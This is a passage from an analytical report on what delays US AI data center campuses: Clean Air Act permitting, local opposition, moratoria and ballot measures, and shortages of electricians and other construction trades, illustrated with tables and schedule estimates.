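A proposal that EPA (2026) announced on May 11 would write this approach into the rule, and appears to go further by allowing certain cement pads, wiring and piping. In *EPA Proposes New Rule Clarifying “Begin Actual Construction” under Clean Air Act*, Roth and Fisher (2026) say the dividing line is whether a component emits pollution. EPA had planned to propose the rule in January and finish it by September 2026, but did not publish the proposal until mid-May. Comments were still arriving at the end of June, including the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026). Until a final rule takes effect, developers have to rely on guidance, which gives them less protection in court. Some states also have stricter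 rules.

The main risk in building early is that a half-finished campus puts pressure on the agency to approve the permit. Guerra's complaint about Abilene would apply to every project that used the new rule. The developer also risks the agency refusing the permit or requiring a different design.

EPA has also tried to shorten its reviews of operating permits. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* explains that EPA doesn't have to use its full 45-day review period. But the public's 60-day window to petition against a permit still starts when the full 45 days would have ended, so an early decision doesn't remove the uncertainty any sooner.

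The most ambitious of these ideas is to build on federal land. In July 2025, the Department of Energy chose sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina for private AI data centers with their own power. The sites have plenty of land and, in some cases, strong grid connections. But leasing them is a federal decision, so it requires the NEPA review that a private site usually avoids. Neighbors of the former nuclear weapons sites also have reason to ask how construction would affect the cleanup there. All three campuses that have reached a gigawatt are on private land.

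### Which permits set the opening date

In the illustrative 30-month schedule for a campus's first building, permits take six months and are on the critical path. If a rezoning takes 12 months, the first workload starts in month 36 instead of month 30, because crews can't start clearing the land until the rezoning is approved. A site with by-right zoning avoids this risk. Stormwater, building and occupancy approvals rarely cause as much delay, because they are quick and a developer can apply for them while other work continues.

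How much an air permit delays a campus depends on where the campus gets its power. Suppose the developer applies at month 4 for a major permit, which takes a year, and the campus runs on a gas plant that takes 13 months to build, as at Abilene. The plant is then ready at month 29, and the first workload runs at month 34. If the campus needs only a minor permit and it arrives within the original six months, the plant is ready by month 23, before commissioning starts, so the permit causes no delay.

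EPA's new approach doesn't bring the first workload forward in that case. Under a strict reading of the old rule, crews could clear the land but couldn't lay foundations until month 16, and the first workload would still run at month 34. Starting the buildings earlier only means finishing them before the gas plant is ready. If the campus has grid power and needs the major permit only for backup generators that take six months to install, the change brings the first workload forward from month 34 to month 30.

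Even very large gas plants can get a major permit in Texas. The state approved 93 turbines totaling more than 5 GW for Fermi America's campus near Amarillo, despite residents' concerns, according to E&E News' *Texas approves data center behemoth’s massive gas power play*. The state must answer objections in writing, and TCEQ's *Executive Director’s Response to Public Comment* on a Fermi permit is 28 pages long.

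For most campuses on private land, the approvals most likely to delay the opening are rezoning, the air permit for on-site power, and any state or federal approval the power supply depends on. Bye's broader claim that permitting is the main bottleneck fits transmission lines better, since they typically take around ten years to build and can need agreements with hundreds of landowners.

Like satellite databases, permit files leave out projects that never got started, so they probably make the process look faster than it is. They include Misae's 22-day wait in Texas, for example, but not a developer who avoided a state with a year-long review. Developers also spend time looking for a site where permits are easy to get, which offsets some of the time they save on the permits themselves.

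## Local opposition, moratoria and lawsuits

Permit files rarely include projects that residents stopped early. The most widely quoted count of such projects comes from Data Center Watch, which has tracked local opposition in the United States since 2023. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security firm, and sells its detailed reports.

### Counts of blocked and delayed projects

The table combines Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* with figures that other publications took from its reports. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* gives the earliest total, and S&P Global gives the number of projects for the second quarter of 2025. The 2025 total comes from The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026), and the data for the latest quarter come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

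| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | – | $64 billion | – |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| All of 2025 | – | $156 billion | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

(The periods overlap, so adding up the column would count some projects twice.)

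Data Center Watch described the first quarter of 2026 as roughly matching all of 2025, although the value of the projects was 17% lower. In the second quarter of 2026 the value fell by almost half but stayed well above the 2025 average of $39 billion a quarter. A few very large projects can change these totals a lot. Just 20 projects in the second quarter of 2025 made up 63% of that year's value.

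The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, according to Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026). It was 843 in the next report, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI数据中心反对声浪高涨，美国680亿美元项目遭搁置* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story. Opposition may have surged and then leveled off, but a more thorough search for groups in the first quarter would produce the same pattern.

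The free summary of the first-quarter report doesn't define "blocked" or "delayed", or divide the $130 billion between them. A $10 billion campus whose zoning hearing is postponed by a month could therefore add as much to the total as one that a county permanently rejects. This is the data's biggest weakness for estimating when campuses will open.

The dollar values are also hard to convert into computing capacity. In Epoch AI's cost model, a campus with a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion with servers and network equipment, or $12 billion without them. The $130 billion could therefore represent about 3.4 GW or almost 11 GW, depending on what developers included in their announcements. That quarter's 75 projects would then average 46 MW or 144 MW each, so most of them must have been much smaller than a gigawatt campus.

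It can be hard to tell whether opposition caused a delay. Early in 2026, Natelli Investments withdrew its applications for a 250 MW campus in Wake County, North Carolina. The developer blamed zoning rule changes that had pushed back construction, but residents had also protested, petitioned and spoken at public meetings. According to Rogelberg, the first-quarter report lists other obstacles, including regulation, utility supply and an aging grid. Introl attributes the whole $64 billion to 54 local moratoria. That explanation is almost certainly too narrow, because opponents also use lawsuits and zoning votes.

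Data Center Watch charged $2,500 for its report on the second quarter of 2025. Its customers are presumably developers and investors who want to measure political risk, and a rising count gives them a reason to buy the next report. But the count could also be too low, since a developer who drops a site before filing an application leaves little evidence.

### How opponents slow a project

Most opponents start by asking elected officials to refuse a rezoning. They can also ask for a moratorium, which halts new approvals while officials write rules on issues like noise, water and distance from homes. Some collect signatures to put the question to voters. Others sue, often arguing that the government failed to follow the required procedure, which they can do without proving that the data center would cause any harm.

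The table gives examples, with local moratoria from Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

| Method | Example | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Refused rezoning | Saline Township, Michigan | About a month, ended by a settlement |
| State permit freeze | Texas | 8 weeks |
| Local moratorium | Harpersville, Alabama | 6 months |
| Local moratorium | Superior, Wisconsin | 1 year |
| Local moratorium | Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18 months |
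| Local moratorium | Independence County, Arkansas | Through 2031 |
| State moratorium | New York | Up to 1 year |
| Suit over public notice | Digital Gateway, Virginia | 31 months from approval to the end of the project |
| Referendum | Monterey Park, California | Permanent ban |

Some of these halts delayed no project. Harpersville and Independence County had no data center proposals when they acted, and Superior was reacting to a Google project in a neighboring Minnesota town. Monterey Park is a city of 60,000 people less than ten miles from downtown Los Angeles, according to Baustin's *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (2026). It was never a likely site for a campus that needs hundreds of acres.

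If a developer already has a project, the delay depends on when the moratorium starts and whether officials review applications during it. In the illustrative 30-month schedule for a campus's first building, the developer applies for permits in month 4. If a one-year moratorium starts then and officials refuse to look at applications until it ends, the first workload moves from month 30 to month 42. If they review the plans during the moratorium and approve them as soon as it ends, the first workload moves to month 36. A moratorium that starts in month 11 causes no delay if it exempts projects that already have their permits.

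Opponents also try to recall officials or vote them out. Replacing officials doesn't cancel approvals a council has already given, but it can change the council's next vote. Candidates in several states have blamed election losses on their support for data centers, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). In September, though, Data Center Watch found only limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections.

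### The Digital Gateway in Virginia

The largest project that opponents have clearly helped to stop is the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia. The developers QTS and Compass planned 22 million square feet of data centers on about 2,100 acres next to Manassas National Battlefield Park. The dates below come mainly from All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026).

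| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Landowners who want to sell to developers approach county board members |
| July 2021 | Board starts work on changing the county's land-use plan |
| November 2022 | Board approves the new plan |
| December 2023 | Board approves the rezonings |
| 2026 | Virginia Court of Appeals voids the rezonings |
| July 2026 | QTS drops its appeal to the state's Supreme Court and ends the project |

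Ann Wheeler, the board's chair and a supporter of the project, lost a primary to one of its opponents in June 2023. The outgoing board still approved the rezonings that December, a few weeks before the new chair took office.

The lawsuit was more effective. The court ruled that the county hadn't given the public proper notice before the vote. The ruling left the land-use plan in place, so the developers could have applied again, but by then they would have faced a much less friendly board. Soisson's *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center* (2026) reported the end of the project. Days later, the board unanimously refused to change its plan to allow another campus of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). In September it also voted to end automatic approvals for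 data centers, according to Lewis's *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

The Digital Gateway would easily have been a gigawatt campus. At 22 million square feet, it would have needed only 45 watts of facility power per square foot to reach a gigawatt, about an eighth of the figure for Abilene's data halls. But the plan dates from two years before ChatGPT, and the developers hadn't announced that any AI company would use the site. The case is good evidence that a procedural mistake can end a very large project, but weaker evidence that opponents have taken a training site away from an AI company.

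### Saline Township and Project Jupiter

Two campuses that OpenAI does plan to use went ahead despite organized opposition. Both belong to Stargate.

The board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted four to one in September 2025 against rezoning farmland for the developer Related Digital. The company and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled in October, allowing the campus in return for limits on noise and water use and about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local purposes.

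Small townships are in a weak position in such cases because they may have to pay for years of litigation against a much richer opponent. The vote that residents had won delayed the project by only about a month. Construction began in late 2025 and is still under way.

Project Jupiter is the Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. In September 2025 the county commission approved up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds, which give the developers a long exemption from property tax. Residents and a local group sued in October, arguing that the commissioners had voted on an incomplete application. Crews still started clearing the land that month.

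Jupiter is running late, but the wait for its gas pipeline is probably a bigger reason than the lawsuit. A count of projects that were both late and unpopular would include Jupiter even if the lawsuit hadn't delayed it at all.

### Statewide pauses in New York and Maine

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state with a moratorium on large data centers. The order lasts up to a year and pauses new projects that need more than 50 MW while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and the state's climate goals. Hochul also wants developers to pay toward grid upgrades, so projects may cost more after the pause ends.

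The direct effect on gigawatt campuses is probably small. Large electricity users were seeking grid connections for more than 12 GW of projects in New York, according to Data Center Watch, and not all of those were data centers. The equivalent figure in Texas was over 410 GW. None of the Stargate sites or the three campuses that have reached a gigawatt is in New York.

Maine almost adopted a moratorium first. Its legislature passed an 18-month pause on data centers above 20 MW, which MultiState says would have lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because legislators wouldn't exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. The state did end its tax incentives for data centers, and in November voters in three Maine communities approved six-month moratoria.

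### The Texas permit freeze

A pause in Texas would matter far more. Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026) cites an estimate that the state will get a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure. Texas has already had one pause, which Mesa's *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (2026) describes in detail.

In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott, who had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" nine months earlier, ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection. On September 21, he told the state's environmental agency, TCEQ, to stop issuing permits, including air and stormwater permits, to data center projects until the audits were complete.

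In October, two advocacy groups found that some construction permits had gone through TCEQ's automated filing system despite the freeze. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and switched to paper applications. Abbott lost the election on November 3, and TCEQ was issuing permits again by November 16, before the grid operator had published its findings. One of the first new permits went to a 750 MW gas plant for a $24 billion data center that SpaceX plans in South Texas. The freeze lasted 56 days, so it can't have delayed any project by much more than two months.

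Gina Hinojosa, who won the election, has promised a longer moratorium that would halt approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents (Foxhall, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, 2026). Hinojosa wants laws that require union labor, ban nondisclosure agreements, end subsidies and make developers show that households won't pay more for power or water. Bickerton adds that contracts to supply data centers with water would become unenforceable if they threatened a community's supply.

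Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and most bills passed in the spring wouldn't take effect until September 1. A moratorium covering that whole period would last more than seven months. As governor, Hinojosa can replace Abbott's directives and choose the chairs of TCEQ and the utility commission, but new commissioners need the state senate's approval. Abbott's freeze suggests a governor can stop most permits at short notice.

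Campuses already under construction would be safer than new ones because the moratorium would apply to "any new permits". But large campuses keep applying for permits as they grow, as Crusoe did for its extra turbines at Abilene. Hinojosa has tried to reassure businesses since the election, so the final policy may be milder than the pledge. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, says its members will keep building in Texas, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

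### The ballot measures of November 3

On the day Hinojosa won, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them. Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) sorts the results by type.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centers only | 12 | Approved |
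| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules for areas without them | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning or other approval for a data center | 6 | Defeated |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

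Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. The partial bans often have low limits. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, four towns banned data centers using more than 25 MW, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). A single data hall at Abilene uses 25 MW. Grove City, also in Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 20 MW, 50 acres or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

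These votes are a biased sample of the country, because measures reach the ballot mostly where people already object to data centers. But opponents also won all six local votes held earlier in the year, so a developer who needs a public vote will probably lose it for now. None of the places Bonatesta or Trapnell names has a Stargate site or any of the three campuses that have reached a gigawatt, so the measures mainly limit where later campuses can go.

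### Residents' reasons and developers' replies

Higher electricity bills are probably the objection that concerns the most people, because a new campus can affect customers who live nowhere near it. Lorraine McAvoy, who opposed the project in Wake County, argued that "the consumers of the utility" pay for infrastructure improvements, not the developer. Rogelberg cites estimates that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage, since they also include the cost of delivery.

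Residents also complain about noise from cooling systems and generators, exhaust from gas turbines, and water use where supplies are short. At the Digital Gateway, they objected to large buildings beside a battlefield, new transmission lines, and construction traffic on rural roads. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) connects the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and to years of campaigning by Black environmental organizers. Many people also resent secret negotiations in which local officials sign nondisclosure agreements.

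Developers reply that a campus brings investment, jobs and property tax. Supporters of the Digital Gateway expected hundreds of millions of dollars in tax revenue for the county. The tax argument is strongest where a developer pays the full rate, which is why exemptions like the one in Doña Ana County are so contentious. The jobs argument is weaker after construction, because a finished data center employs relatively few people.

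Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet also say they need the data centers to stay ahead of China in AI, according to 凤凰网科技. Kevin O'Leary, who is backing a $100 billion project in Utah, claims that Chinese money funds some of the national groups that oppose data centers. Experts told Rogelberg that the opposition is organic and that there is little evidence of Chinese interference.

Polls from 2026 show consistent majorities against a data center nearby.

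| Poll | Month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, United States | March | 7 in 10 oppose an AI data center in their area |
| Heatmap Pro, United States | June | 7 in 10 oppose data centers near their homes |
| University of Texas, Texas voters | August | 57% oppose one in their community, 30% support it |
| Bowling Green State University, Ohio | October | 71% favor a temporary ban on new construction |

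Three of the four polls asked about a local data center, and people who oppose one near home may accept it elsewhere. The Ohio result is more worrying for developers because the ban would apply everywhere in the state. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and DCD's *NBC exit poll* reports that 87% called them a factor of some kind. The question combined AI with data centers, so the results don't show how many people voted because of a data center project.

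### Whether projects stop or move

Local opposition so far appears not to have permanently stopped any campus known to be intended for training frontier AI models. Colossus 2 kept growing while the NAACP sued over its turbines. Saline Township refused a proposed campus and then had to accept it. The Digital Gateway is the clearest loss on a similar scale, but it had no announced AI user.

Some blocked projects probably move, since experienced developers often withdraw before a vote and try another county. In October 2025, Microsoft dropped a 244-acre site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site nearby. It also continued to expand its campus in the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant. A count of blocked projects would include Caledonia, even though Microsoft may not have lost any capacity.

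The time a developer loses by moving to another site depends on how much it has prepared there. If officials refuse the permits in month 10 of the illustrative schedule, a developer with no other site has to start again, and its first workload moves from month 30 to month 40. A developer that already controls a second site but still needs permits and a power agreement there can run its first workload in month 36. One that applied in both places at the start loses no time, provided the second site is equally good. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to file duplicate applications, which inflate forecasts of planned capacity.

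National construction figures are consistent with blocked projects moving elsewhere, but they don't prove it. The US had record data center construction in the first half of 2026, while opponents were blocking or delaying projects worth almost $200 billion. Vincent also reports that Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia, the industry's traditional center, in the amount under construction, but developers could have chosen Atlanta for its power supply or cheaper land. Proving that projects moved would require checking whether the company behind each blocked project built the same capacity somewhere else.

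The effects may also take years to appear. The three campuses that have reached a gigawatt took about 15 to 29 months from land clearing to do so, so most campuses opening in 2026 had their land and main permits before the opposition grew. A site that a developer lost in early 2026 might not have opened until 2028.

Moving a project elsewhere also gets harder as more places object. In the first six weeks of 2026, state legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers, and 14 states considered a statewide moratorium. In November, Georgia, where builders have been busy around Atlanta, elected a governor who had campaigned for a statewide pause.

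## Electricians and other construction trades

A developer that has land, permits and a power agreement still needs thousands of workers, often in a place where few of them live. The Abilene campus had more than 9,000 at its peak, according to *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article. Electricians are usually the biggest worry. "It's all about electricians, on every project," Ben Burgett of the builder Gray Construction told Bisnow.

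### The trades and when they work

The table uses the months of the illustrative 30-month schedule for a campus's first building.

| Trade | Main work | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment operators and laborers | Clearing, grading and trenches | 10 to 12 |
| Line workers and substation electricians | Substation and grid connection | 10 to 22 |
| Concrete workers | Foundations and slabs | 12 to 15 |
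| Ironworkers and welders | Steel frame | 15 to 19 |
| Electricians | Switchgear, generators, cables and power to the racks | 19 to 25, with some buried conduit earlier |
| Pipefitters and cooling technicians | Chillers, pumps and coolant pipes | 19 to 25 |
| Controls technicians | Sensors and software that run the power and cooling | Late fit-out to month 28 |
| Commissioning engineers | Tests under load | 25 to 28 |

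Work on different buildings overlaps, so most of these trades are on a large campus at the same time. They can't do much of each other's work, so a site can run short of electricians while it has plenty of ironworkers.

Commissioning a whole site takes longer than the three months shown for one building. Bontigui and colleagues put it at three to eight months. Factories can test individual units before delivery, but the grid supply, generators and batteries are first connected to each other on site.

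### Why electrical work takes so many hours

Electricity reaches a rack through a long chain of transformers, switchgear, backup batteries and cables. Electricians install and connect all of it, and data centers duplicate much of the chain so that the computers keep running when a part fails. An AI rack draws 40 to 50 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 in older data centers, according to *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS estimates that each megawatt takes about 1,800 hours of electricians' time, while an office building takes 200 to 400.

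Bontigui and colleagues estimate that electricians work 30–40% of the labor hours in data center construction. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) told The Texas Tribune that 45–70% of a data center's construction budget goes to electrical subcontractors. That share probably includes a lot of expensive equipment, so the labor-hours figure is more useful for staffing.

### Apprenticeships and licenses

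Most electricians in the United States learn through a four- or five-year apprenticeship, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year plus classes, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most states then require a test and a license. Pipefitters train for about as long. Someone who starts an apprenticeship now will finish around 2031, roughly three years after most of the Stargate sites under construction are due.

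Apprentices do useful work much sooner than that, under supervision. Scotty Wristen, who owns a small electrical firm in Abilene, hires teenagers straight from high school and told The Texas Tribune that four or five months of costly mistakes are to be expected. The repetitive work on a campus should suit beginners, though the size of the site may not. In *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (Hansen, 2026), Boyd Worsham, who runs the training organization NCCER, says these jobs are overwhelming even for someone with 45 years in the industry.

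### Electricians needed per gigawatt

There is no official count of electricians on data center sites, so any figure per gigawatt is an estimate. The table gives three estimates in electrician-years (one electrician working full time for a year).

| Method | Calculation | Electrician-years per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS's hours for electricians | 1,800 hours × 1,000 MW / 2,000 hours a year | 900 |
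| CSIS's total labor, SemiAnalysis's electrical share | 5 worker-years × 1,000 MW × 30–40% | 1,500 to 2,000 |
| Abilene's peak workforce, SemiAnalysis's electrical share | 4,500 workers × 29 months / 12 / 1.176 GW × 30–40% | 2,800 to 3,700 |

The lowest figure is probably too low. CSIS took its mix of trades from official statistics on companies that construct commercial buildings, but two thirds of electricians work for specialist electrical contractors, which are in a different category.

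The Abilene estimate assumes that the average workforce over 29 months was half the peak. The true average may have been lower, since only about 1,000 workers were on site in January 2025, eight months into the job, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The peak may also include crews who built the gas plant and the substation. On the other hand, workers on long weeks put in more than 2,000 hours a year.

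Estimates of peak headcount vary even more than estimates of total labor. Chmura, a consultancy, cites a range of 0.7 to 2.0 workers per megawatt. OpenAI's proposal for a 5 GW campus included 14,000 construction jobs, or 2.8 per megawatt. Abilene's builders expected a peak of 5,000 workers for 1.2 GW, or about 4 per megawatt, according to Converge Digest. The actual peak was nearly 8 per megawatt. Speed explains some of the difference, since 2,000 electrician-years of work requires 1,000 electricians if the job lasts two years but 2,000 if it lasts one.

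The next table multiplies the estimates by Goldman's figures for US data center openings (8.5 GW in 2025 and a forecast of about 14 GW for 2026). It compares the results with the 821,000 electrician jobs that BLS counted in 2025.

| Electrician-years per gigawatt | Electricians needed at 8.5 GW a year | Electricians needed at 14 GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 7,700 (0.9% of the total) | 12,600 (1.5%) |
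| 2,000 | 17,000 (2.1%) | 28,000 (3.4%) |
| 3,700 | 31,500 (3.8%) | 51,800 (6.3%) |

Data centers therefore need a small share of the country's electricians, even on the highest estimate. But demand is growing quickly relative to supply. Going from 8.5 to 14 GW a year takes between 5,000 and 20,000 more electricians, while the number employed rose by only about 15,000 in the year to May 2025. These figures also exclude power plants and grid connections, which need the same workers. EnergyNow (2026) reports that the power sector needs another 207,000 transmission and grid connection workers.

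A single campus can need far more electricians than the local area has. If 30–40% of the Abilene campus's peak workforce were electricians, it had 2,700 to 3,600, or 4–5% of all electricians in Texas. At the state's average rate, a metropolitan area of Abilene's size would have about 400, so the rest had to come from elsewhere.

### Estimates of a national shortage

The most common figure for how many more workers the construction industry needs comes from Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade association. *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026), an article in ABC's magazine *Construction Executive*, puts the number at 349,000 in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027, across all trades and all kinds of construction.

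ABC's model starts from forecasts of construction spending and adds about 3,450 jobs for each extra $1 billion in inflation-adjusted spending. It then adjusts for current job openings, unemployment and expected retirements. ABC attributes most of the need for new workers in 2026 to retirement, despite the AI boom.

ABC's estimate of how many new workers the industry needs depends heavily on its spending forecast. A year earlier, ABC had put the need for 2026 at 499,000 (Raffetto, 2025, *Construction Industry Needs 439,000 New Workers by 2025*). It has since cut that figure by 30%, to its lowest annual estimate since 2021, because it expected less construction overall (ENR, *Construction’s Labor ‘Relief’ Masks Structural Risk as Demand Cools*). Data center construction was growing quickly throughout, so the industry-wide total is a poor guide to how hard it is to staff a campus.

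ABC's ratio also fits data centers badly, because much of the money spent on them goes to equipment made elsewhere. At 3,450 jobs per $1 billion, a gigawatt campus would take about 41,000 worker-years, based on Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion excluding computers. That is four to eight times the totals implied by CSIS and by Abilene's workforce.

CSIS addresses the question more directly by estimating labor per megawatt. If AI investment keeps growing through 2030, it expects the country to need 140,000 more skilled workers, for about 50 GW of capacity. If the boom ends like the dot-com bubble, it expects a need for 63,000. Both totals include power plants, which CSIS assumes take more labor per megawatt than data centers.

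Bontigui and colleagues compare demand and supply state by state and expect a shortage of electricians to begin in 2027 and be worst in places like Texas and Ohio. They assume that each gigawatt will keep needing about the same amount of labor, and they leave out the savings from factory-built equipment.

Some reports describe ordinary job openings as a shortage. Bisnow wrote that BLS predicts a shortage of about 81,000 electricians a year, but that figure was the bureau's forecast of openings, most of which employers fill. The current forecast is 72,700 openings a year, of which only about 7,600 come from growth in the number of jobs. The rest replace people who retire or change occupation. BLS therefore already expects 727,000 openings over a decade, more than the half a million new electricians that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has said the country may need over the next ten years.

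Nearly everyone who publishes these numbers has an interest in them. ABC, whose members are mostly non-union contractors, wants a new visa program and more support for its kind of training. Sherwood cited ABC's figure in testimony to Congress for another contractors' group, and the testimony promoted that group's own apprenticeships. The IBEW gains members and bargaining power when electricians are scarce. SemiAnalysis sells its labor model to investors.

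### Contractor surveys and official statistics

The latest large survey is the *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis*, which the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC) published with NCCER in September 2026. Among firms with openings for electricians, 81% had trouble filling them, the highest share for any trade. The shares were nearly as high for mechanics (79%), cooling technicians (77%) and concrete workers (76%), so contractors seem to have trouble hiring for almost every trade.

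Worker shortages had delayed projects at 42% of firms, down from 45% a year earlier, and were the most common cause of delay. Late or scarce electrical equipment came next at 29%. AGC doesn't report how long the delays lasted or how many were on data center projects, which only 28% of the firms had worked on in the previous year.

Contractors also blamed data centers for more competition for skilled workers (58%), pressure on wages (49%) and higher turnover (30%). These percentages cover only firms that reported on such effects. Local samples can be very small; only about six firms responded in Georgia, the busiest state for data center construction in June.

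In the same survey, 37% of firms had cut their workforce by at least 5% and 34% had expanded it by that much, which suggests a weak market. Among firms with more than $500 million in revenue, though, 79% had expanded.

Official statistics show much less strain. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) and the bureau's profile of electricians. Data for the earlier year come from *Electricians salary*, a page that republishes the bureau's data.

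| | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians employed, excluding the self-employed | 742,580 | 757,220 | 2.0% |
| Median pay, electricians | $62,350 | $63,190 | 1.3% |
| Median pay, all occupations | $49,500 | $50,980 | 3.0% |

Electricians' pay rose less than half as fast as other workers', which suggests that they did not become much scarcer nationally. However, the BLS figures are a year and a half old and leave out overtime, a large part of what data center jobs offer. They also combine three years of responses, which smooths out sudden changes.

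A local boom would barely change national pay figures. Paoli (2025), in *Construction workers are earning up to 30% more*, reported a premium of up to 30% for data center work. If 3% of electricians received the full 30%, average pay for all electricians would rise by 0.9%, and the median might hardly move. Vacancy statistics don't show demand for electricians specifically, because the government counts openings only for construction as a whole.

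### Pay and poaching in Abilene

In April 2026, Wristen told The Texas Tribune that five employees had left for data center jobs, some after five or eight years at the firm. Wristen paid $20 an hour, while the Abilene campus paid $35 plus overtime and a daily allowance. According to Bontigui and colleagues, Crusoe had raised wages by 30% to attract workers to the site.

In November, Wristen told CNBC that data centers paid at least three times as much and that another local company had lost 42 workers in one day. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), which summarizes CNBC's story, notes that the pay comparison is one electrician's account.

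The April and November figures may both be right. An electrician who works 60 hours a week on the campus at $35 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours, earns $2,450 a week. A 40-hour week at $20 an hour pays $800, so the campus job pays about three times as much before the daily allowance.

Low local pay accounts for much of the gap. At $20 an hour, a full-time electrician earns less than about 90% of electricians nationally. The campus's $35 is only 15% above the national median. Workers were leaving some of the country's worst-paid electrical jobs for a rate that would be ordinary in many cities, plus a lot of overtime.

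Builders who lost workers faced delays. Gene Lantrip, who builds homes in Abilene, said houses were taking two months longer than before the data centers arrived. His electrical subcontractor had lost two lead workers and several helpers.

### Delays or higher wages

People disagree about whether a shortage of electricians delays campuses or only makes their owners pay more to hire workers away from other jobs. For a gigawatt campus, the evidence so far points more to higher pay than to delays.

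The owners can certainly afford to pay electricians more. At 2,000 electrician-years per gigawatt, 2,000 hours a year and $35 an hour, electricians' wages come to $140 million. Doubling them would add about 0.4% to the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates a campus costs, including its computers. Even a short delay to equipment worth $26 billion would probably cost more than doubling the wages.

Abilene's builders also found far more workers than they expected to need, and SynMax's data show US builds getting faster in 2025. Both facts are hard to reconcile with a severe national shortage, though more electricians might have sped up the projects further.

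A slowdown in other construction has made workers easier to attract. Deloitte reports that total US construction spending was 1.7% lower in August 2026 than a year earlier, and that spending on factories fell 19.2%. Private spending on digital infrastructure rose 90% in the year to September. Electricians who wired chip and battery plants already know how to work on large industrial sites. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) projects that data centers will make up only 4.5% of US construction in 2030, although the work is concentrated in a few regions.

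Higher pay works less well when every developer offers it. One campus can hire electricians away from homebuilders, but if ten campuses raise wages together, they will hire some of their workers from each other. Training new electricians takes years. In the illustrative schedule, if electrical work sets the pace, a contractor that can hire only three quarters of the electricians it planned for would need eight months for fit-out instead of six. The first workload would then start in month 32 instead of month 30.

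Few people have blamed a specific delay at a large campus on a labor shortage. The clearest case involves Oracle's data centers for OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported that some of them had slipped from 2027 to 2028, partly because of a lack of workers, but Oracle disputed this. CNBC's story from Abilene didn't attribute a delay of any specific length to the shortage. Satellite images can't show whether a lack of electricians caused a delay.

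Surveys of the whole construction industry combine delays in building houses with delays in building AI campuses, though these are different problems. A contractor that loses its electricians to a data center will truthfully report a delay caused by a labor shortage, even if the data center opens on time.

### How soon new workers could arrive

The table separates measures that bring electricians to a site from those that increase the number in the country. The times are rough.

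| Response | When it helps | More electricians nationally? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay and travel allowances | Within weeks | Mostly no |
| Agreements to accept other states' licenses | Weeks to months | No |
| Training | About 5 months for simple tasks, 4 to 5 years for a license | Yes |
| Visas for foreign electricians | After new federal rules and state licensing | Yes |
| Moving work into factories | Often more than a year after ordering | No, but the site needs fewer |

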